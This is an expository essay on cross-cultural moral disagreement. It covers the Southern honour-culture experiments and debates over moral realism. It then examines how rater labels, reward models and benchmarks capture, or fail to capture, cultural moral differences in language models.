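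In surveys, white southern men were no more likely than northerners to endorse violence in general, but more likely to approve of it in self-defence or in response to an insult. They were also more likely to say that someone who failed to fight was "not much of a man". According to *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* (Collier, 2013), southerners were almost twice as likely as midwesterners to call violence in response to an affront "extremely justified".

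Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues then studied the question in a laboratory, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*. Their participants were white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the North and some from the South. As some participants walked down a narrow hallway, a member of the research team bumped into them and called them an "asshole". Control participants walked down the same hallway undisturbed.

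In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers rated 85% of the insulted southerners as at least as angry as amused, compared with 35% of the insulted northerners. All the students then completed a story in which a man tries to kiss another man's fiancée. The second experiment, with 173 students, measured two hormones in saliva before and after the bump: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance.

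| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, control | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with an injury or a threat of one | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a 250-pound man, 6 feet 3 inches tall, walked straight at the participant down a hallway too narrow for both. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away on average, but insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

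Several other measures showed no effect. Insulted southerners saw no more hostility in photographs of faces or in ambiguous stories, and they did not volunteer for stronger electric shocks to prove their toughness. The difference in visible anger was weak and inconsistent in the later experiments, perhaps because participants were chewing gum and had been told not to talk. Cohen and colleagues suspect that more typical samples would show larger differences, since these students came from well-off families and had chosen to study in the North.

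Hormones and hallway behaviour are not moral judgments, since a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The surveys come closer to measuring moral judgments, as do two field experiments that Nisbett and Cohen describe in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*. In one, employers across the United States received letters from invented job applicants with criminal records. One applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern and western companies answered the killer with more understanding than northern ones did. Southern employers were also more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while northern employers treated the two alike.

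In the other experiment, newspapers wrote stories from a supplied set of facts about a stabbing that followed an insult to someone's family. Southern and western papers portrayed the attacker more sympathetically and his actions as more justified. Control conditions in both experiments indicated that this sympathy was for violence in defence of honour, not for crime in general.

### Would the difference over insults last?

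The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue by elimination that this disagreement would probably survive better conditions. Northerners and southerners seem to agree about the facts, including that "asshole" is an insult. They live in similar economic conditions under the same kind of legal system, so they are not applying one principle to different circumstances. Neither group appears irrational. Self-interest is also an unlikely explanation, since it is hard to see how southerners benefit from being "quick on the draw".

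They add a second case, from unpublished research by Kaiping Peng and others. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where a riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities do not know who did it, and they frame an innocent man. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether riots would cause pain.

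An argument by elimination works only if its list of alternatives is complete, and Doris and his colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not. Collier thinks they overlooked a difference in belief that Nisbett and Cohen had themselves recorded. Southerners think an insult concerns their own reputation, whereas northerners think it reflects only on the person who delivered it. Southerners are also more likely to expect a man to lose standing if he does not show toughness, and to think that honour norms keep the peace. On this reading, both groups want social order but disagree about how to get it. Collier compares the southerners with the French defenders of duelling whom David Hume discussed in the eighteenth century, who claimed that the practice encouraged good manners. He also doubts Brandt's Hopi example, because Brandt reported that adults frequently scolded children for rough play with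 birds.

The third experiment partly supports him. Southerners who were insulted in front of a witness guessed that the witness thought them less manly, though their opinion of their own manliness did not change. But if fear for their reputation explained the rest of their behaviour, a public insult should have affected them more than a private one. Cohen and colleagues predicted this but did not find it on most of their measures. Perhaps the habit of responding is so strong that southerners respond even when no one is watching, but in that case the belief about reputation may no longer be causing the response.

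A belief about reputation can also be true without settling the moral question. Aksoy and Szekely (2025), in *Making Sense of Honor Killings*, recount the case of Basma, a Jordanian woman who ran away with another man. Her family endured six years of ostracism and taunts before her 16-year-old brother killed her. Afterwards her sister said, "Now we can walk with our heads held high". An outsider can accept that the family's disgrace was real and that the killing ended it, and still think the killing was terribly wrong. Agreement about the social consequences of dishonour would therefore leave some disputes about honour unresolved.

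*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes Nisbett and Cohen's deterrence theory of honour and describes honour as a system of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, honour norms differ radically from liberal ones, which strengthens the case that the disagreement is deep. Yet the paper concludes that honour's principles are morally plausible in some contexts, and that this supports pluralism without threatening realism.

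Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, ask whether the evidence is about right and wrong. An employer may write a kind letter to a man who killed in a brawl because he finds the act easier to forgive, while agreeing that it was wrong. Or northerners and southerners may agree that an insult excuses some violence and differ only about how much. The first point seriously weakens the letter experiment, which measured sympathy, but does less damage to the surveys, which asked what was justified. On the second point, a difference in how much weight people give an insult is still a fundamental disagreement, and the two groups will reach opposite verdicts when the violence is within one group's limit but beyond the other's. Fraser and Hauser agree with the general conclusion, but they base it on the study of actions and omissions among the rural Maya.

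### Opinions that nobody has examined

Fitzpatrick grants that the disagreements may be real and asks why they persist. He borrows a theory that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada. In this theory, children absorb the norms of the people around them automatically and mostly unconsciously. Later, when they see someone break a norm, they feel anger or disgust and judge the act wrong, without being aware of the process that produced the judgment. People can also reason consciously about morality, but seldom do.

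If this is right, a southerner's approval of a punch and a northerner's disapproval are both unexamined judgments, the kind that reflective equilibrium starts from. We cannot infer from a survey of such judgments what people would conclude after reflection. Fitzpatrick argues that Doris and his colleagues have not tested the method that realists rely on, though he does not predict that the two sides would agree if they used it. His objection applies equally to the Maya study.

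Stich argued in 2009 that the method would not help much. He thought people would revise a few judgments to remove inconsistencies but mostly keep the morality they started with, so two people from different cultures would still end up with different moralities. Realists can reply that coherence demands far more than consistency, because a person's beliefs must also support and explain one another, and few inherited moralities could meet that standard without major changes. Some also think that reflection should include reading literature and meeting people with other views, which can change a person's mind more than argument does.

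Neither side has shown whether moral disagreements would survive information and reflection. Fitzpatrick admits that the method is too vague to yield a prediction. It does not specify, for example, whether someone may give up a factual belief because it conflicts with her morality. He also concedes that people reflect badly, since they tend to look for support for what they already think and to miss the merits of opposing views. His argument protects realism, but if hardly anyone reflects well enough to resolve a disagreement, hardly anyone can be confident of having found the moral truth.

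Judging by the honour research, northern and southern white men probably gave somewhat different weight to an insult as a reason for violence. Living in one country with shared laws and newspapers had not removed the difference by the 1990s. It is unknown whether careful reflection would remove it.

### Disagreement among philosophers

Leiter thinks it is better to look at moral philosophers. They are trained to reason, know one another's arguments and have spent years on the questions, so they come closer to ideal conditions than anyone in a survey. Yet utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on welfare, and Kantians, who think some duties hold whatever the effects, still disagree about what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians still disagree about justice.

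The persistence of disagreement among philosophers is good evidence that intelligence, information and effort do not guarantee agreement. But it may be too early to give up on it. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that people had pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time. Others note that philosophers are probably not much less biased than other people. Many of their disputes also concern general theories rather than particular cases. A utilitarian and a Kantian can condemn the same lie for different reasons, and almost all philosophers accept that pain is bad and that parents should care for their children. Leiter's argument might also apply too widely, since philosophers disagree just as persistently about free will and the nature of numbers, and few conclude that those questions have no answers.

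Leiter's evidence also bears only indirectly on disagreement between cultures. Utilitarians and Kantians often work in the same department and grew up in the same country. If their disagreement is radical, then radical disagreement can arise without a difference of culture, and a dispute between two cultures may have the same source as a dispute within one.

A disagreement can be a reason for doubt even if it is not radical. Sarah McGrath argues that your belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to hotly contested issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. Her argument requires only that two people are equally well placed now, so it doesn't depend on what they would believe under ideal conditions. But it concludes only that they lack knowledge now, and both might come to know the answer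 later.

### Evidence from discussion and history

A more direct approach is to improve people's conditions for inquiry and see whether their views move closer together. In experiments, people have revised a first moral reaction to fit a principle they hold, and researchers have been able to prompt more reflection. Asking people to think of counterexamples, as described earlier, made them hold some supposedly absolute values less absolutely. These experiments show that individuals can change their views, but not that members of two cultures would converge.

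An experiment on the honour dispute could test this in five steps:

1. Recruit northerners and southerners who disagree about whether a man may hit a stranger who insults him, and record their verdicts privately.
2. Give everyone the same evidence about what happens to men who fight and men who walk away.
3. Have mixed groups meet several times, with each side restating the other's reasons to the other's satisfaction. Have comparison groups meet equally often to discuss something unrelated.
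4. Ask for private verdicts on new cases, so that nobody is simply repeating the group's answer.
5. Ask again six months later, after people have returned to their usual company.

If information and reflection ended a disagreement between two cultures, and the agreement lasted, the original disagreement was probably not radical. A disagreement that persisted would be harder to interpret, because a defender of convergence could always ask for more time or better discussions. Repeated failures to reach agreement would still be some evidence against convergence. Researchers cannot test a hypothesis that predicts agreement only under conditions nobody ever reaches.

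Historical cases cover longer periods than experiments do, but they lack controls. People once argued fiercely about slavery, and hardly anyone defends it now. Realists such as Michael Smith cite this as evidence that moral inquiry can lead people to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another explanation, which relativists can accept: Americans already had arguments against slavery before the Civil War, and eventually accepted what their own values implied. On either account, the disagreement was not permanent. Self-interest also helps explain why it lasted so long, since slaveholders had a lot to lose by admitting they were wrong.

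However, American slavery ended through war rather than argument. Agreement can spread because one side wins, controls the schools or has goods that everyone wants. Fitzpatrick notes that globalisation might reduce moral diversity by letting one culture dominate others, which would not be a sign that they had converged on the truth. Contact can have a similar effect without force, as when children adopt the opinions of a fashionable foreign country without considering the arguments.

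Historians can look for evidence of whether moral views converged through reasoning or pressure. Reasoning is a more likely cause if people changed their minds before anyone compelled them to, if some did so against their own interests, and if the new opinion outlasted the pressure. Abolition has some of these features, since some people gave up slaves or campaigned against a trade that enriched their own country. But many others accepted abolition only after defeat, so the same convergence can have both causes.

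It also matters whose opinions we count. Enslaved people had not agreed to slavery, so the claim that the United States once accepted it mainly describes people with power. When a society seems to change its mind, part of the change may be that it has started listening to people who had disagreed all along.

Countries' answers to many questions in the World Values Survey grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, so contact and education have not reliably produced convergence within 40 years. This does not show that the disagreements are radical, because nobody supposes that the respondents were reasoning under ideal conditions.

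### Mackie's argument from relativity

Suppose some disagreement did survive full information and reflection. J. L. Mackie's "argument from relativity" holds that variation in moral codes counts against objective values. He did not think disagreement alone was enough to show this, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas variations in moral codes are "more readily explained by the hypothesis that they reflect ways of life". In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Nisbett and Cohen explain honour among herders in a similar way.

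Mackie's explanation implies only that we can account for moral variation without mentioning moral facts. To conclude that there are no moral facts, he would need the best explanation of the variation to imply that none exist. People in a fishing village know more about tides than people inland because of how they live, but there are still facts about tides.

Philosophers have tried to fill the gap in two ways. Some extend the explanation. If ways of life explained why people agree as well as why they disagree, and why they have moral convictions at all, we would not need moral facts to explain any of this. Others add a premise about knowledge, such as David Wiggins's claim that if something is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. If realism were true, we would then expect less disagreement in such circumstances than we would find.

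A realist can reject the premise, or accept it for only some moral truths. In *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch argues that disagreement does not undermine realism even about plain judgments of right and wrong. Some realists concede that certain questions have no definite answer, perhaps because the values involved are incommensurable. But if a question had no answer, competent people should notice this and become less confident, and the people in the fiercest disputes are often very confident.

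### Beliefs, relative truths or attitudes

Philosophers also disagree about what a moral disagreement is. R. M. Hare raised the problem in 1952 by imagining speakers who all use "good" to commend people and actions but apply it by very different criteria. To adapt his case, suppose herders call a man good if he avenges every insult, and townspeople do so if he lets insults pass. Tom has just beaten a man for insulting him. A herder says Tom is good, and a townsman says he is not.

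If "good" simply refers to whatever property each group applies it to, then the herder who calls Tom good has said that Tom avenges insults, and the townsman who denies it has said that Tom does not let them pass. Both statements are true and they do not conflict, yet the two men plainly disagree. Hare concluded that their disagreement lies in what they commend, which makes it more like a clash of commands than a conflict of beliefs.

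Realists reply that two groups can refer to the same property even if they apply a word very differently, because one of them may be making many mistakes. Richard Boyd explained how by arguing that a word such as "water" refers to whatever causally regulates people's use of it, even if they know little about what it refers to. If one property regulates both groups' use of "good", the herder and the townsman have conflicting beliefs about that property.

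Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered Boyd with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to guide one another. But suppose our use of "right" is regulated by whether an act produces the most happiness, and theirs by whether it obeys certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the word then refers to different properties on the two planets. If we said it was right to frame an innocent man to stop a riot, and they said it was not, the theory implies that we would not be disagreeing. Most people feel that we would be. If they are correct, the word's role in guiding action matters more to the disagreement than the property that regulates its use.

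Realists have proposed other theories of reference to avoid this result. Some suggest that people on the two planets disagree about what "right" *should* refer to, although the same puzzle then arises about "should". The main positions describe the quarrel over Tom as follows.

| View | What the herder and the townsman are doing | Can both be right? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Holding conflicting beliefs about one moral fact | No | Explaining how their words refer to the same thing |
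| Relativism | Making claims that are each true by their own group's standards | Yes, each by his own standards | Explaining why they seem to contradict each other |
| Expressivism | Expressing attitudes that they cannot both act on or satisfy | Neither states a fact in the realist's sense | Explaining why moral talk sounds so much like talk of facts |

The positions are closer than the table suggests. Many relativists accept that the two men's attitudes clash even though both statements are true. Others hold that the men disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it, so no observer can count both as right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, some expressivists accept talk of moral beliefs and moral truth, provided that calling a moral statement true means only affirming it.

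A researcher can classify the quarrel without choosing among these views. She can find out whether the herder and the townsman have the same act in mind, what they believe about its effects, how much weight each gives to an insult, and whether their verdicts change after they talk. A realist, a relativist and an expressivist could accept all her findings and still disagree about whether one of the men is mistaken.

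The word "radical" needs more care, because a realist who counts unsystematic thinking as a shortcoming will not apply it to some disputes that others would call radical. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting the conditions her respondents met. For example, all three philosophers can use the finding that respondents still disagreed after reading the same evidence and meeting six times.

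## What training data and tests of language models record about cultural disagreement

Moral disagreements between cultures enter language models through the text they learn from, which people in many cultures write, and through ratings of their answers, which people in several countries give during later training. Documents often give reasons for a verdict, but ratings seldom do, and most tests of models record only verdicts or words for values. If a model answers a moral question differently in Hindi and in Russian, the difference could therefore belong to any of the five kinds, or have nothing to do with culture.

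### How labels lose their reasons

Developers pay people, known as raters or annotators, to judge texts, for example by labeling them safe or unsafe or by choosing the better of two answers. Suppose a chatbot advises a family to hide a mother's cancer diagnosis from her. Ten raters judge this advice, six from community A and four from community B. The table shows what is left of their judgments as developers simplify the data.

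| What the developers keep | Example | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Each verdict, reason and community | "Unacceptable, because she has a right to decide" (B) | Whatever nobody asked about |
| Each verdict and community | 5 of 6 in A accept the advice, and 1 of 4 in B | The reasons |
| The verdicts | 6 accept, 4 reject | Which community objects |
| The average, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | Whether people disagreed or were all unsure |
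| The majority verdict | Acceptable | Any sign of an objection |

One rater may reject the advice because she expects the mother to find out anyway, a belief that those who accept the advice don't share. Another may reject it because he thinks the mother has a right to decide, which may reflect a different value. Labels recorded without reasons don't distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan measured part of this loss in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), using 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for five moral concerns such as care and purity. Most tweets had labels from three or four people, who often disagreed. A standard model that ignored who gave each label scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels, while a model that learned each annotator's habits scored 72.8. But when the researchers merged the second model's predictions into one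 label per tweet, it did worse than the standard model. A model can therefore score well on merged labels while missing much of what individual people would say.

The annotators' labelling habits may not reflect their moral values. They labelled which concern a tweet expressed, not whether they shared it, and one annotator found fairness in tweets more readily than another did. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so their work can't establish whether culture affected the labels.

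Developers lose information in a similar way when they train a model on people's preferences. They usually fit a score to each answer, called its reward, using this formula:

chance that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of X − reward of Y))

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that tells the mother the truth, the formula fits best when that answer's reward is about 0.41 higher than the other's. The difference is the same whether raters form two firm camps, split 60 to 40, or all lean slightly towards telling her. In both cases, training the model to earn high rewards will push it towards telling her the truth.

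*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) describes a model whose reward depends on both the answer and the value behind each preference. On a set of about 169,000 preferences, the model predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that ignored values. The small gain may mean that values explain little in these data, or that the seven groups of values, such as "justice and rights", were too broad.

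### Region, moral values and offensive comments

Some datasets keep the raters' backgrounds. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language comments from social media. Each person rated 40 comments and then answered the moral foundations questionnaire that Atari and colleagues developed. The researchers grouped people in two ways: into eight regions of the world, and into six clusters with similar answers to the questionnaire. For each group they calculated:

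cohesion = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with people outside it

A figure above 1 means that members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Six of the eight regions had figures significantly above 1, and the highest were sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). The Indian and Chinese cultural regions had figures of 1.04 and 1.00. Of the six moral clusters, one had a figure of 1.46, another had 0.75, and the other four were close to 1. Region was therefore a more reliable guide than moral cluster to how people would rate a comment.

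Even so, region explained little. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people from the same region often disagreed. Davani and colleagues say that individual moral values shape the regional differences, but this comparison doesn't show it. Comparing people from different regions who have the same moral profile could test the claim. The clusters may also partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements, since people in one cluster agreed strongly with everything and people in another agreed with little.

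The ratings could hide disagreements of the first kind, in which people have different acts in mind. Many comments concerned American politics, and participants could say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. Americans are unlikely to have understood American comments less well, so perhaps some participants elsewhere guessed at the meaning and were not rating the same message. "Offensive" is also a thick word. The researchers defined "extremely offensive" for only half the participants, so comparing the two halves could show how much people disagree about the word.

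Comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation divided the regions most. Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. This does not fit a simple division between Western and non-Western regions. But a region's majority may be only two people, because the study guaranteed just three ratings per comment from each region.

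### How far grouping by value reduces disagreement

Parappan and Henao measured how much of the disagreement about a text disappears once one knows the group behind each label. They used entropy, which is zero when all labels match and highest when they split evenly. If *p* is the share of raters who chose a label, the formulas are:

entropy = −sum of (*p* × log *p*) over the labels

fall = (entropy of all labels − average entropy within groups) ÷ entropy of all labels

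Suppose four people call a text safe and four call it unsafe. The entropy of their answers, using base-2 logarithms, is 1. If everyone in one group of four says "safe" and everyone in the other says "unsafe", the entropy within each group is 0. Grouping people this way lowers the entropy by 1, so it accounts for all the disagreement. If the groups split three to one in opposite directions, the entropy within each is 0.81, and grouping lowers the entropy by only 0.19.

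The ValuePrism dataset contains about 31,000 situations with 218,000 labels, each recording whether a stated value, right or duty supports or opposes an act. The DICES dataset contains 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people.

| Dataset | How the researchers grouped the labels | Average fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | Three groups of similar reasons | 0.85 |
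| ValuePrism, duties | Schwartz's ten values | 0.98 |
| ValuePrism, rights | Four groups of similar reasons | 0.97 |
| ValuePrism, rights | Schwartz's ten values | 0.99 |
| DICES | Gender | 0.02 |
| DICES | Gender and ethnicity | 0.21 |
| DICES | Gender, ethnicity and age | 0.38 |
| DICES | Gender, ethnicity, age, locality and education | 0.51 |

The figures for values and for demographic groups measure different things, although values seem to explain nearly everything and groups about half at most. ValuePrism groups each label by the reason attached to it. For example, putting an injured animal out of its misery has opposite labels for the right to life and the right not to suffer. Anyone who knows which right a label refers to can usually guess the label. But one person can find both rights compelling, so this is a conflict between considerations and not necessarily between people. The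 dataset doesn't identify raters or their cultures.

The DICES figures have a different problem. The five characteristics allow 120 combinations, but only 60 people rated each conversation, so many raters must have been in very small groups. A group of one has zero entropy whatever that person values. Entropy would therefore fall further as the researchers added characteristics, even if none of them mattered. Small groups may also inflate the ValuePrism figures, since a situation has only about seven labels on average. Randomly formed groups of the same sizes would show how much of the fall comes from group size. Parappan and Henao found that their model's predictions became less accurate with random groups, but they did not use such groups to check the entropy figures.

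Even a genuine fall of 1 would be evidence only that disagreement follows the lines between groups, not that their values are incommensurable. Two communities that both value honesty and peace of mind could give opposite answers to a case, with no dissent within either, because they weigh those values differently. Different beliefs about how the news affects patients could produce the same split. And if everyone recognised both values but found no common measure for them and picked an answer almost at random, the fall would be close to zero even though the values were incommensurable.

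### Matching survey answers

Many tests measure whether language models can reproduce what people in different countries tell pollsters. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* used the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew survey of people in 39 countries about eight moral topics. The researchers scored a model's answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to a pair of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They repeated this with five pairs of moral terms and two sentence patterns.

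Survey scores for the same topic varied far more between countries than the models' scores did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the five models. In the Pew data it was 0.138, compared with 0.006 to 0.032 in the models. The models also failed to identify which topics divide countries most, and on average they rated acts as more justifiable than people did.

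These results are weak evidence about current models. All five models tested were small and old, with at most 774 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and two were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Sentence probabilities are also in different units from survey answers, so it is hard to say how large their variance should be. The models' failure to identify the divisive topics is better evidence, because a correlation does not depend on the units.

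Larger models do better on some measures. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) correlated the scores of about 20 models with survey scores for each country-topic pair.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
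| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |

A correlation of 0.5 does not show that a model can predict how countries differ. People nearly everywhere disapprove of stealing, and much less so of divorce, so a model could give the same answers for every country and still correlate well with the survey. If two-thirds of the variation in survey scores lay between topics, for example, the worldwide average for each topic would correlate with the scores at 0.82. To test whether models predict cultural differences, the researchers would need to compare countries on one topic at a time. The largest average errors were on political violence, suicide and stealing, so many models were inaccurate even on acts that most societies condemn.

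How the researchers coded the surveys adds further uncertainty. In both studies, they replaced "don't know" and missing answers to the World Values Survey with 0, although the lowest real answer was 1. This makes a country look stricter if many of its people declined to answer. For the Pew survey, Mohammadi and colleagues gave "not a moral issue" the same score as a refusal to answer. This hides a possible difference in values between someone who considers drinking alcohol morally neutral and someone who condemns it.

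### The same dilemma in six languages

Other researchers describe a situation in full and translate it. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two sets of dilemmas from English and one from Chinese. A fourth set, UniMoral, needed no translation because Kumar and Jurgens (2025) had collected people's judgments in each of the six languages.

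The models' verdicts differed considerably between languages. If the models had adopted the morality of each language's speakers, their answers in Hindi should have matched those of Hindi speakers reasonably well. The table shows how well the models' answers matched the majority answer in UniMoral, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Language | Match with speakers' majority answer |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
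| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The match was worst in Hindi and Arabic, so weaker model performance in those languages probably explains much of the difference. The results for the Chinese dilemmas also support this explanation, because the models matched the Chinese annotators' answers best when given the dilemmas in Russian.

Farid and colleagues also asked the models to explain their verdicts and studied the explanations of one, Qwen3.5-27B. Another model, Llama 3.3, labelled the ethical theory behind each explanation. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common type in five languages, while reasoning from duty was the most common in Hindi. The researchers note that the Hindi result resembles the importance of duty in Indian traditions, but the models agree so poorly with Hindi speakers about what to do that they are a doubtful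 guide to how those speakers reason. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict.

Farid and colleagues then traced phrases from the answers of a third model, OLMo-2, to its training documents. Matching documents with web addresses were usually in the language of the answer (97% for English and 89% for Chinese). Only about 3% of the English text matched word for word. They conclude from this that models reach similar moral reasoning from different local sources. This is plausible, but the similar reasoning was found in different models from the one whose sources were traced, and a shared phrase does not show that a document influenced the verdict.

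### The morals of stories

People also express values when they say what a story teaches. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people in each language wrote a moral for each story, 588 in all. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same while imitating native speakers from the relevant country. Wu and Piper then scored how similar the morals were in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings.

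Nearly all the models wrote story morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. Among human morals, they slightly preferred those by people from their own country.

Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but their human data suggest that the models are missing differences between individuals. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the variety in the morals people wrote therefore came from individuals rather than cultures, and the models lacked the variety found even among people in one country. To test whether the models also understate cultural differences, one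 would have to measure how much more similar a model's morals are within a language than between languages, and compare that with the 0.011 for people.

The researchers also had two models label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o labeled 36% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten, compared with 3% of the models' morals. Gemini labeled only 5% of the human morals that way. In both sets of labels, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the human morals did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. Someone who read only the models' morals might conclude that cultures agree more than they do, in part because some human morals, such as one Dutch writer's "fate always finds you", fit no standard category.

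### Values in real conversations

The largest test, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), used 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages between people and three versions of Claude, the company's chatbot. A version of Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. The researchers reduced these values to four scales, each running between two groups of values, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

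The languages differed most on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, often by affirming people's ideas, and the most rigour in English and Russian, often by challenging assumptions. If two people asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, they could come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic doesn't know why the languages differ. Some languages have much less training data than others, and writing in some may come more from professional settings. Anthropic also hasn't decided how much of the variation is desirable, since norms of conversation differ between languages.

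The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the model labelling the values belonged to the same family as the models under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out bias between languages in the labels. More importantly for moral disagreement, warmth and rigour describe how Claude replied, not what it judged right. Claude might tell a user to keep a promise warmly in Hindi and bluntly in Russian.

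### What kinds of disagreement the tests could detect

The next table matches each test to the five kinds. It treats a model's answers as if they were a person's, so it shows the most each test could detect.

| Test | What it records | Kinds it could detect | What else might explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | People's verdicts on comments and their general moral concerns | Opposed verdicts, with hints of different weights | Different understandings of the comment |
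| Mohammadi and colleagues | Verdicts on acts named in a word or two | Opposed verdicts, but not their source | The format of the question |
| Farid and colleagues | Verdicts on described dilemmas, with explanations | Different weights or an unshared value | Weaker performance in some languages |
| Wu and Piper | One-sentence lessons from a story | Different understandings of the story; different emphasis on shared values | Variety between individuals |
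| Anthropic | Value words that fit a reply | Different emphasis on shared values | Norms of politeness; the labelling model |

None of these tests could detect values without a common measure, because none includes a trade that can be refused and records the refusal. They also don't collect a full description of an action's properties separately from the verdict, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how much of a gap comes from beliefs about the action and how much from the weights given to those properties. The explanations in the study by Farid and colleagues come closest to such a description, but a model that has just condemned an act may describe it in a way that fits the verdict, as people do.

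### Small changes in the question

A difference between countries or languages is weak evidence of cultural disagreement if rewording the prompt can produce one just as large. Wu and Piper mostly gave the models instructions in English. When they translated the instructions into the language of the story, the morals GPT-4o drew from the stories became more alike across languages, while Gemini's became less alike. Both models were given the same stories, so whether local-language prompts seem to bring out cultural differences depends on the model tested.

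The format of an answer can matter too. Mohammadi and colleagues asked OpenAI's models directly for a number from −1 to 1, because they could not obtain the probabilities they used for the other models. The OpenAI models had some of the highest correlations with the surveys, perhaps because they contain more information about public opinion, or perhaps because asking for a number works better. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

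*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet on 55 items from the World Values Survey, asking each once as a survey question and once as a request for advice. This design can separate culture from format. If a model answers a survey question about divorce as a Swede typically would, but advises an unhappy wife as an Egyptian typically would, neither answer alone describes its values.

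Results can also change with the set of dilemmas. Farid and colleagues tested whether words associated with care made models more likely to call an act permissible. In the translated dilemmas, they did in four of the six languages. In UniMoral, the researchers used raters' own scores for care instead of words in the text, and these scores didn't predict the models' choices in any language. The two analyses measure care differently, so they don't contradict each other, but reporting only one would misrepresent the values reflected in models' answers.

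### Language is not culture

Most of these tests use language as a proxy for culture. Wu and Piper paired each language with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil, and recruited people who lived there. They acknowledge that a language can span several cultures and a culture several languages. The Anthropic study compares languages without regard to country, so its figure for Arabic combines users in Morocco, Iraq and anywhere else people write to Claude in Arabic.

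In a study by Davani and colleagues, all participants read the same comments in English, but people in sub-Saharan Africa rated them differently from people in North America. A model that adjusted its values only to the language would treat English speakers in Lagos and Toronto as members of the same culture. It would also fail to account for many of the Korean Americans in the studies of cancer diagnosis, who may write to a chatbot in English and still expect relatives to shield a dying parent from the news.

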